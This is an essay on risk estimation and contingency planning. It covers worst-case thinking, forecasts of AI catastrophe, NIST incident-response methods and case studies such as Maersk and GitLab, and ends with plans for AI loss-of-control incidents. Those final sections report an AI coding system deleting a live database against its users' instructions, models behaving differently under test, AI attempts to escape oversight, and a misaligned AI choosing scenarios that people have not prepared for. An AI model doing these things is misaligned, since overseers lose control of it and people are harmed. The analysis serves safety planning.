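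Planning as if a breach has occurred does not determine how much to spend on preparation. This hardly matters for a large company, since breaches are common enough to justify some preparation. An AI developer can likewise assume that one of its systems is trying to escape oversight and ask what that system could reach. Whether the answer justifies spending $1 million or $1 billion still depends on how likely such an attempt is.

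### Schneier's case against worst-case thinking

People who keep supposing the worst may start to expect it. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, criticised the habit of imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He had just attended a conference where the moderator asked a panel of security leaders for their nightmare scenarios. Later that day, he told the audience that his own was that people would keep talking about such scenarios.

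Schneier objects that worst-case thinking concentrates on what could go wrong and neglects both how likely it is and what drawbacks the precautions have. Parents who considered only the worst case, for example, might never let their children leave the house, to protect them from predators.

It also shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who wants to act, who then has to prove that the worst case is impossible, which can't be done. Schneier would put the burden on whoever proposes a change.

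Worst-case thinking can also justify opposite actions. A new nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a power shortage might lead to social collapse. A month after the Icelandic ash cloud closed Europe's airspace, Schneier noted that planes might crash if they flew near the ash, but patients waiting for transplant organs might die if the planes didn't fly.

Schneier's last objection is that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance. The less people know about a threat, the more freely they can imagine it, and they may come to treat missing evidence as a reason to act. He thought this could lead to hasty, dangerous acts, because people who expect the worst feel they cannot wait for proof.

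These are good objections to treating a disaster as certain. They are much weaker objections to preparing in proportion to the risk, because an expected-loss calculation already includes the probability of the disaster and the cost of the precaution. The objection about opposite actions is most serious when both choices could end badly. Offline backups carry no danger comparable to losing all the data, whereas a government that stopped AI development might avoid one disaster but leave the work to a less careful rival. Schneier's rule about the burden of proof is difficult to apply to AI, because a company that trains a much more powerful system and a government that forbids it are both changing the status quo.

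Some security practitioners think their colleagues have the opposite fault. Wright (2025), a threat intelligence consultant at the security company Recorded Future, argued in a conference talk that teams should plan with "the most severe degree of pessimism". In Wright's view, teams that try to predict likely threats forget that some attackers will take enormous risks for huge gains, and so are repeatedly caught out. The talk's examples were devastating attacks that few people had thought possible. They show that people underestimate some threats, but they leave out the feared attacks that never happened. Wright also asks teams to treat the worst case as plausible rather than certain, so the disagreement with Schneier is smaller than it first appears.

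### Precautions that no evidence can rule out

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, identifies a logical problem in how security experts justify precautions. A successful attack proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because the attack may not have come yet. This means nobody can refute an expert's claim that a precaution is necessary, since that would require showing that some system is secure without it. New evidence can therefore add to the list of necessary precautions but never remove one.

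The expert might claim only that the precaution improves security. Researchers could then compare people who take it with people who do not. But if both groups fare equally well, the expert can still explain the result away:

- The precaution may matter only in an emergency. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than other passengers unless the ship sinks.
- Attackers may have found an easier route for the time being.
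- The attack may be too rare to measure. If it hits one user in a million each year, a reliable comparison would need millions of users and several years.

A reader of *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Schneier's (2016) blog post about the paper, objected that security is a matter of degree. That is true, but people can use the same excuses to defend claims about degrees of security.

Security advice that cannot be tested accumulates. For example, experts tell people to use a strong, different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. Herley could find no organisation that supported its password rules with evidence of better outcomes, and he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble.

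Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. For example, one can test the claim that lifeboats save lives when a ship sinks. Teams can often test contingency plans by rehearsing them. Google's simulated restores tested whether engineers could recover lost mail from tape, and how quickly. An AI developer can similarly test whether its staff can shut down a system within an hour. It is much harder to test whether the same procedure would work on a highly capable system that resisted.

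Predictions of disaster, like claims about precautions, can be impossible to disprove. Someone who says AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, but gives no date, can never be proved wrong. Many researchers have made more specific predictions.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

The table below shows how much the estimates differ. The 2022 figures come from a forecasting tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) summarises the results. The 2023 survey figures are from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), and the late 2025 figures are from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or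 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects the individual estimates, which come from current or former staff of leading AI companies.

| Who and when | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
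| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Evan Hubinger (Anthropic), 2026 | Extinction | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving (formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI), 2026 | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams (OpenAI), 2026 | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

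Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. A million deaths is a far smaller disaster than extinction, and the 272 experts were assuming business as usual. When they assumed practical safety measures instead, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five.

But people also disagree widely when asked the same question. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% from an audience at Harvard, who were asked a slightly altered version of the question. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

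The wording of a question can affect the estimate even more than who is asked. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI before 2100. When the researchers asked in a follow-up for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. The two answers differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 700.

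Agreement among estimates would not establish the probability either. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models, their answers clustered around 10%, but those answers probably reflected what people had written. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has estimated 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

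### Whether the estimates should guide policy

Hubinger's figure drew wide attention in September 2026, and some critics objected to giving any number. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies expertise that nobody has. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in detail that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a tested theory or their own track record, and that forecasters of AI catastrophe have none of these.

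Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. For AI risk, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer the larger ones are. They can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable model of technological progress and politics.

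That leaves the forecasters' track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor test with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another also knows it but never answers below 1%, and so exaggerates any smaller risk. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the higher score under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another rule.

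These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes luck matter more. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic rule. But the number needed grows a hundredfold each time the exaggerator's minimum falls by a factor of ten, so a good record on elections and wars is still weak evidence of skill with tiny probabilities.

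The logarithmic scoring rule may also push estimates upwards. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer giving a higher number. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to forecast its risks, which would raise estimates further.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions that officials could not explain to the people who bear the burden, though they don't object to the forecasts as research. A guess can have large consequences when used in an expected-value calculation. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The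 multiplication is right, but nobody can measure a reduction of 0.1%.

Forecasters reply that policymakers can't avoid probabilities. An official who calls the risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, using a word that people interpret differently. Numbers also let people check whether someone's views are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-aided attack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic's estimate could rise by up to a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, without inconsistency. A worried colleague who starts at 10% and thinks the attack 80% likely could go no higher than 12.5%. The attack should therefore raise the sceptic's estimate by a far larger factor, and both can say so in advance.

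Forecasters add that group estimates can track a developing danger even when each case is unusual. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Those estimates could be scored within months, but if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it.

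The forecasters are right that people who decline to give a number are still making a judgement about the risk. Anyone who rejects a plan that breaks even at an annual risk of one in 15,000 is acting as if the risk were lower. But this does not make any particular estimate reliable, and wording alone can change estimates enough to reverse most decisions. The reasonable course is to use methods that don't depend on a single figure.

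### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes replacing the single probability with separate measures of evidence and ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

Three faces of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the *Belief* that a roll will show a star is 1/6. At most four faces could have one, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

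An expert on AI can divide their judgement in the same way into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I), which together add up to 1. Then:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- probability = C ÷ (C + N)

In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could still have the same Belief. This would happen if the sceptics' values for C, N and I were 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's were 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against one.

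The method can also combine experts. In one of Lohn's examples, expert A puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and expert B at 20%. An analyst considers each of them only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance. A's values are then 0.045 for catastrophe, 0.255 against and 0.7 for ignorance. B's are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7. The analyst multiplies each of A's values by each of B's and sorts the results:

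1. **Catastrophe:** both experts point to it, or one does and the other does not know. (0.045 × 0.06) + (0.045 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.06) = 0.076.
2. **No catastrophe:** the same sum with the values against it comes to 0.408.
3. **Ignorance:** neither expert knows. 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
4. **Conflict:** the experts contradict each other. (0.045 × 0.24) + (0.255 × 0.06) = 0.026.

Under Yager's rule, the analyst adds the conflict to the ignorance, for a total of 0.516. The combined Belief is 0.076 and the Plausibility is about 0.59.

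The combined Belief is higher than either expert's own because the method treats the two experts as independent sources of evidence. But AI experts have mostly read the same papers. For sources that aren't independent, Lohn recommends a different formula, which works more like an average and gives a Belief of 0.052.

The 30% matters even more. If the analyst treats what the experts left over as ignorance, the same 15% and 20% produce a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. If the analyst treats it as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.03. Lohn accepts that the method still tries to "quantify the unknowable" and that different rules can give strange results. When officials ask experts for a probability, Lohn wants them to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. These two questions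 may be the method's main value.

### Ranges of probability

A simpler method is to take the lowest and highest probabilities that seem credible and check whether they lead to different decisions. The company's $150,000 precaution breaks even at 0.5% a year. If the credible range is 0.6% to 3%, the company should buy it without needing to argue about the exact figure. If the range is 0.1% to 3%, the method doesn't settle the decision, but it shows that the company needs to find out whether the probability is above or below 0.5%.

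The estimates for AI can be used in the same way. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% comes to about one in 20,000 a year. Hubinger's 10% within a decade comes to about one in 95 a year. The AI contingency plan in the earlier example broke even at about one in 15,000, for a catastrophe that kills three million people. Catastrophes of at least that size must be at least as likely as extinction, so the plan would at least nearly pay for itself at the lower figure and would pay for itself many times over at the higher one, provided that it would halve the damage.

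The method assumes that the ends of the range are reliable. A quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero, and at zero no plan is worth carrying out. If the range includes every number that somebody has defended, the method will rarely determine whether a plan is worthwhile.

### Plans that do acceptably in every scenario

Planners can also leave probabilities out and compare how each plan performs in several possible futures. One way is to calculate each plan's *regret* in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. The planner then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

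Suppose the company is planning for the next ten years and has a third option, a complete duplicate of its systems. The duplicate would cost $1 million a year and reduce the damage from a wipe-out to $500,000.

| Plan | Cost with no wipe-out | Cost with one wipe-out | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $40 million | $29.5 million |
| Backups and a rehearsed rebuild | $1.5 million | $11.5 million | $1.5 million |
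| Duplicate systems | $10 million | $10.5 million | $10 million |

A planner looking only at the worst case would choose the duplicate, because $10.5 million is the smallest loss in that column. The company would then make the mistake Schneier describes, spending an extra $8.5 million to save $1 million in a disaster that may never happen. A planner minimising regret would choose the backups instead, because regret counts what a precaution costs when nothing goes wrong.

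Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for AI. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect these to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that when the forecasts are so uncertain, and whether a policy should also have to work if the risk is high. The reader has a point, because a plan tested only against mild scenarios may be useless in the severe ones that were the reason for planning.

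The method assumes that the planner has listed the right futures. Adding a sufficiently terrible future can reverse the choice, however improbable that future is, so the method is again open to Pascal's mugging. The planner therefore still has to judge roughly how probable a future is when deciding whether to list it.

### Separating the scenarios from the prices

None of these methods helps with a threat that nobody has thought of. The proposal by Carpenter and colleagues to have one group write catastrophe scenarios and another price them is meant to shorten the list of such threats. It works in rounds:

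1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who does what and in what order.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters also update their estimates for incidents that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures into a revised estimate of the total risk and publishes it with the scenario.
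5. The agency writes a new scenario, and the process starts again.

In one of their scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI system to help produce a nerve agent and then exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway to it. If underwriters gave a scenario a probability of one in 1,000 a year and a cost of $50 billion, it would add $50 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst with only a 40% chance of thinking of that scenario unaided would, on average, miss $30 million of that amount.

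The underwriters work separately from the people who write the scenarios, so that a story is not rated as likely just because it is frightening. Underwriters who did not help write a story are freer to decide that it is very unlikely. But they may be frightened too, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that overanxious underwriters could inflate a risk enough to trigger an unnecessary ban.

In the US government's Atlanta car-bomb exercise, the cited precedent, insurers mainly had to estimate their losses. The exercise therefore offers little precedent for the harder task of estimating how likely an attack is.

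The mathematical model behind the proposal also depends on assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, although there is no real catastrophe to check them against. It also assumes that the average loss is finite, which some studies of cyber losses put in doubt. Catastrophes in the model arrive independently and at a steady rate, but one newly discovered weakness can set off a series of attacks. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI system might learn which scenarios people have prepared for and choose another. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make the exercise's findings harder to share.

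A detailed scenario can be useful even if its estimated probability is badly wrong, because it shows where someone could intervene. In the subway case, a company or government could watch for suspicious requests to AI systems, security agencies could check laboratories for the necessary materials, and officials could warn passengers.

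## What a contingency plan contains and when it works

A scenario can show where people might intervene, but someone still has to decide in advance who will act, in what order and how fast. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the bureau that issued the 1979 guideline on risk analysis, publishes a standard method for doing this. Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010) describe the method in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*. They wrote it for US government agencies, but any organisation can use it. They acknowledge that major disruptions with long-term effects may be rare, but want plans to allow for them anyway.

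### Making the plan

The method has seven steps:

1. Write a policy that says who is responsible and how often they must back up data, train staff and test the plan.
2. Carry out a *business impact analysis*, which works out what the organisation would lose if each of its systems stopped.
3. Install preventive measures, such as generators and fire suppression.
4. Choose a recovery strategy, including where staff will work if they lose the building.
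5. Write the plan.
6. Test the equipment, train the staff and rehearse.
7. Update the plan as systems and staff change.

The business impact analysis starts with the organisation's work rather than its machines. In an invented example from the guide, an agency can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 30 hours without preparing reports, because news outlets would start to report concerns. The planner then traces which computers each task depends on and sets two targets for them:

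- The *recovery time objective* (RTO) is the longest a system may stay down before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- The *recovery point objective* (RPO) is the point before the failure to which the organisation must be able to restore its data. It limits how much recent work the organisation can lose.

Suppose the company in the earlier example can survive 48 hours without processing orders. Once the computers are back, staff will need 12 hours to enter the orders they took on paper, so the RTO is 36 hours. If the company backs up its data every midnight, a crash at 6 p.m. destroys 18 hours of records, and a crash just before midnight destroys almost 24. If it can't tolerate losing more than one hour of records, it needs an RPO of one hour and has to copy its data at least every hour.

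Meeting the RPO depends on the latest backup being usable. If attackers entered the network three weeks before they struck, the recent backups may contain their malware, and the company may have to go back three weeks to find a clean one.

Standby sites that allow faster recovery cost more. A cold site has little more than space, power and network connections, so it is cheap but takes longer to start using. A hot site already has the equipment and support staff, and a mirrored site keeps a live duplicate of everything. Swanson and colleagues suggest plotting the cost of an outage against the cost of recovering from it, and choosing the point where the two curves cross.

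Their chart leaves out how often outages happen, which matters a great deal for rare ones. In the earlier example, duplicate systems cost $850,000 a year more than offline backups and reduce the damage from a wipe-out by a further $9.5 million, so they are worth the extra money only if the chance of a wipe-out is above about 9% a year. At 1%, the company should choose offline backups and accept the slower recovery.

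The written plan has three phases. First, staff assess the damage and a senior official decides whether to activate the plan. Recovery teams then restore the most important systems, at another site if necessary. Finally, they check that everything works and return to normal operation. Every team leader needs a deputy, because some people may be unreachable in a disaster.

Organisations can check a plan by testing it or by talking it through. Testers might cut the power to a server or time how long it takes to phone everyone on the emergency list. In a *tabletop exercise*, the people responsible talk through their response to an invented incident. The discussion may reveal that two teams each expect the other to call the regulator, but it won't detect technical faults such as a blank backup tape.

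### Responding to an attacker

A fire does not adapt while people are fighting it, but an attacker may. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, give NIST's current advice on handling attacks. The work falls into six tasks:

1. Prepare: decide who has the authority to disconnect or shut down systems, and keep current lists of equipment, software and data.
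2. Detect: monitor networks and facilities at all times, and look beyond the machines that are obviously infected. A team that underestimates an incident may leave the attackers free to continue elsewhere.
3. Contain: stop the incident from spreading, for example by isolating an infected computer. Some teams let attackers carry on in a closed-off environment to gather evidence, but the delay may give them time to break into other systems.
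4. Remove: delete the malware, disable the stolen accounts and fix the weaknesses that let the attackers in.
5. Recover: check the backups for signs of attack before restoring from them, and check the restored systems before using them. After a highly sophisticated intrusion, the organisation may even have to replace its hardware.
6. Learn: record what happened and what the team did, and change the plan accordingly.

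The previous version, from 2012, arranged this work in a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. According to Nelson and colleagues, this suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. An organisation that waited until recovery was over to share its lessons could suffer the same attack again before then.

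The 2025 version therefore replaces the circle with six functions from NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework. Three of them (govern, identify and protect) are ongoing, while detect, respond and recover make up the response. Staff pass on lessons from any function as soon as they learn them. The new version also gives roles to lawyers, press officers, human resources staff and outside suppliers, and drops the detailed technical instructions, which change too quickly for a fixed document. The tasks have changed little, and planners have borrowed the same sequence for AI incidents.

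### One plan for many causes

Swanson and colleagues describe how to plan for the loss of a system, whatever caused it, and deliberately give no separate instructions for fires, floods or attacks. This is the main reason preparing for an unlikely event can take few resources.

Suppose the company's 1% yearly chance of losing all its systems comes from four causes: 0.4% from ransomware (malware that encrypts data so that criminals can demand payment), 0.3% from a faulty update, 0.2% from a fire and 0.1% from a malicious employee. The $150,000 package of backups and rehearsals breaks even if the yearly chance of such a loss is 0.5%. No single cause reaches that level, so a company that considered them one at a time would reject the package each time, even though their combined chance is twice the break-even level. The package would also help against causes that nobody has listed, which is why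 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in SC Magazine UK, asks firms to prepare for a "wide array of unexpected shocks".

The cause still matters once recovery begins. After a fire, the company can trust its off-site backups and immediately restore its systems from them, but after a ransomware attack it has to remove the attackers first, or they may encrypt the restored systems too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Their data was intact, and technicians could repair many of them by deleting one file, but often had to do this on each machine separately. A company with a general plan for "all systems down" would have known how to contact its staff and keep serving customers, but would still have needed specific instructions for the repair.

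A sensible plan therefore has a long general part and short supplements for particular causes. Nelson and colleagues accept that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation. They suggest writing them for the most common types of incident and for urgent tasks that could arise in many emergencies, such as rebuilding the system that checks users' identities.

### Maersk and the Ukrainian grid

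Maersk had trouble with that job after the NotPetya attack. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that the company had around 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold the map of a network and control who can log in. They copied their data to one another, so each served as a backup for the rest. Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once, and NotPetya wiped every one it could reach.

Staff had backups of most other servers, between three and seven days old, but these were of little use without a domain controller. They eventually found one intact in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived. The connection was too slow to send the data to Britain, so employees carried it there by plane.

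Maersk's staff improvised much of the ten-day rebuild that followed, which is some evidence against the premise that nobody can improvise an adequate response. But the rebuild depended on a lucky power cut, and an offline copy of a single domain controller would have cost almost nothing compared with the $250 million or more in losses from the attack. Greenberg also reported that Maersk had approved and funded a security overhaul before the attack, but senior IT managers did not carry it out because it did not count towards their bonuses.

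In the Ukrainian case, attackers broke into three regional electricity companies on 23 December 2015 and remotely opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. They also wiped computers, damaged the devices that let control rooms send commands to substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

The companies restored power within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. This worked because the equipment still had manual switches and the companies had people who knew how to use them. Their control centres were still not fully working two months later. A more automated utility with fewer field crews might have taken much longer to restore power. Both attacks were also far less severe than the strategic cyberattack some defence planners had feared, so they are weak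 evidence about how such plans would work if a whole country lost its power and communications.

### Working without computers

British officials now urge ordinary businesses to prepare for something similar. In 2025, attacks on the retailer Marks & Spencer and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover left them without key systems for weeks, as The Independent reported. The NCSC responded by advising firms to keep their contingency plans on paper, according to the BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*. If a plan and the list of people to call exist only on the company network, they may be unreadable when the company needs them.

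Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* adds that firms should prepare phone trees, in which each person calls several others, and ways of keeping records by hand if email fails. Ministers also wrote to business leaders in October 2025. According to *UK* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the official advice, firms should test whether they could keep operating during an attack and recover quickly afterwards, and should make their suppliers do the same and share the results.

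The advice has since become more detailed. Page (2026) reported in *NCSC sounds resilience warning as cyberattacks threaten real-world disruption* that in April 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to be ready to operate through "severe" attacks that disrupt the physical world as well as stealing data. In longer guidance published later that year, the centre asks organisations to identify their "minimum viable operations", the few activities they must keep going, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*. The collection that includes NCSC's *Preparing for highly disruptive cyber incidents* divides recovery into immediate activities, recovery during a continuing investigation, and rebuilding.

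Paper copies are cheap, but someone has to replace them when phone numbers and systems change. Working by hand is harder to sustain, and Swanson and colleagues consider it acceptable mainly for short disruptions. A shop can write down its sales for a day, but after several weeks it may no longer know what is in its warehouse. Firms therefore need to plan how to rebuild their systems as well as how to work without them.

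### Whether plans reduce losses

There is little good evidence that plans and exercises reduce losses, and much of what exists comes from vendors. IBM, which sells incident response services, reported in 2023 that breaches cost an average of $1.49 million less at organisations that did a lot of planning and testing than at those that did little. This does not show that planning caused the difference, because organisations that rehearse their plans probably also have more security staff and better defences.

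Figures from Semperis, which sells recovery software, are less encouraging. In its survey, 96% of companies said they had a plan for a cyber crisis, yet seven in ten had suffered an event in the past year that halted critical functions. A Semperis executive told IT Brief UK that this showed a dangerous gap between how ready companies think they are and how they respond. But a recovery plan is meant to shorten a stoppage, not prevent it, and the figures do not show how long the stoppages lasted. The survey also included very few companies without a plan to compare with the rest.

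There is even less evidence for tabletop exercises. One expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine thinks realistic simulations are more useful because they build "muscle memory" for working under pressure. This is plausible, but it is an opinion rather than a measured result. Tabletop exercises are much cheaper than simulations, and it is reasonable to talk through a plan before disconnecting a data centre to test it.

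Repeated exercises within one organisation are more informative. Google's drills and trial restores show that its staff became better at carrying out their plans, but not how much money that saved. Much better evidence may never exist for rare disasters, because no company loses all its systems often enough to compare results with and without a plan.

A plan can be worth its cost without working perfectly. At a 1% yearly chance of a wipe-out, the $150,000 package pays for itself if it reduces the damage by $15 million. The earlier calculation used the $30 million reduction the company hopes for, so the package could work half as well and still break even.

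### How plans fail

A plan that relies on untested backups can be worthless. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores software projects, accidentally deleted its main database. GitLab then found that none of its five backup or copying methods had worked reliably. The regular backup program had been failing because it was the wrong version, and the mail system had rejected the emails warning the staff. A routine trial restore would have exposed the problem. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer happened to have made for another purpose about six hours earlier, and would otherwise have lost far more data.

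Other organisations rehearse but avoid the worst case. Swanson and colleagues let planners test either a worst-case incident or a likely one, and planners have good reason to choose the likely one, since a severe test can cause a real outage, as some of Google's have. But a company that only practises losing one building may never notice that its plan depends on help that others will want at the same time. For example, several customers can rent the same standby site, which may not have room for them all after a regional disaster. Equipment suppliers may serve hospitals first, and transport may stop. An exercise involving one company will usually miss these problems unless the organisers deliberately make that help unavailable.

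Some organisations write plans mainly to satisfy auditors or regulators. Every US federal information system must have a contingency plan, but agencies can decide how often to test it. In 2010 NIST removed a statement from its templates that the more important systems needed a yearly functional test, because no rule required one. An auditor can easily confirm that a plan exists and was signed this year, but finding out whether it would work takes much more effort.

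BP's response plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, which US regulators had approved before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, listed walruses among the animals that a spill might harm, though none live there. It also named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents" because they serve mainly to reassure outsiders that an organisation can control a danger. They are most likely to survive when the disaster is rare, since years may pass before anyone has to use them. An auditor could learn more by asking when staff last restored the whole system from backups, and how long it took, than by reading the plan.

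## Contingency plans for severe AI incidents

Researchers have begun to write contingency plans for losing control of AI systems, but most are still proposals from research institutes. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the most relevant work had appeared within the previous year. Gruetzemacher divides the task into detection, verification, response and recovery, closely following the NIST cycle for responding to computer attacks. Responders contain the system, then eliminate the threat before lifting containment, much as a company must remove attackers before restoring its backups. Verification matters because a false alarm could lead people to shut down services that millions depend on.

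An AI incident may differ from an ordinary attack in that the responders depend on the system they are trying to contain. A company that uses an AI model to watch its network and write its software has to plan how to do both without it.

### Detecting, escalating and containing

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, is one of the earlier plans for such incidents. Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers did not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Detection relied on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can modify and run openly available models where nobody is monitoring them. Somani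 and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and a set of criteria for it, improve the standard tests, and share information, including who holds large amounts of computing power.

Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider making companies report incidents. Employees of AI companies should have a protected way to raise the alarm.

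A threshold for declaring an emergency is hard to set because most alarms about a rare event are false. Suppose a developer's monitoring software checks a million sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. That is 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If one session a year is a real attempt to escape oversight, and the software catches it, staff still have to find it among the 36,500 false alarms. They cannot treat every alarm as an emergency, so they need a first response that causes little disruption, such as pausing the session, and a rule for which cases to escalate.

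Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient, since containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They therefore ask developers to prepare fast, flexible measures and governments to help protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model where the developer cannot shut it down.

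### Deciding what counts as loss of control

A team can't escalate incidents consistently unless it knows what counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found large differences. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. One AI coding system wiped a live database after its users had told it not to change anything. That could count as loss of control under the EU's wording but not under the report's, because the users easily regained control. A definition that is too broad encourages false alarms, which may lead people to dismiss the whole subject.

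Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead:

- **Deviation:** the event causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the event causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do so, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A review of 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies found 40 scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause harm and met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others involve war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of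 people.

Stix and colleagues graded each scenario by *severity* (how many people it harms, and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to interrupt). They used economic damage as a stand-in for both, on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log(damage in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

Deviation ends at a cost of $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The dollar figure is the US government's inflation-adjusted threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The mildest of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion and scores 71, while extinction scores about 100.

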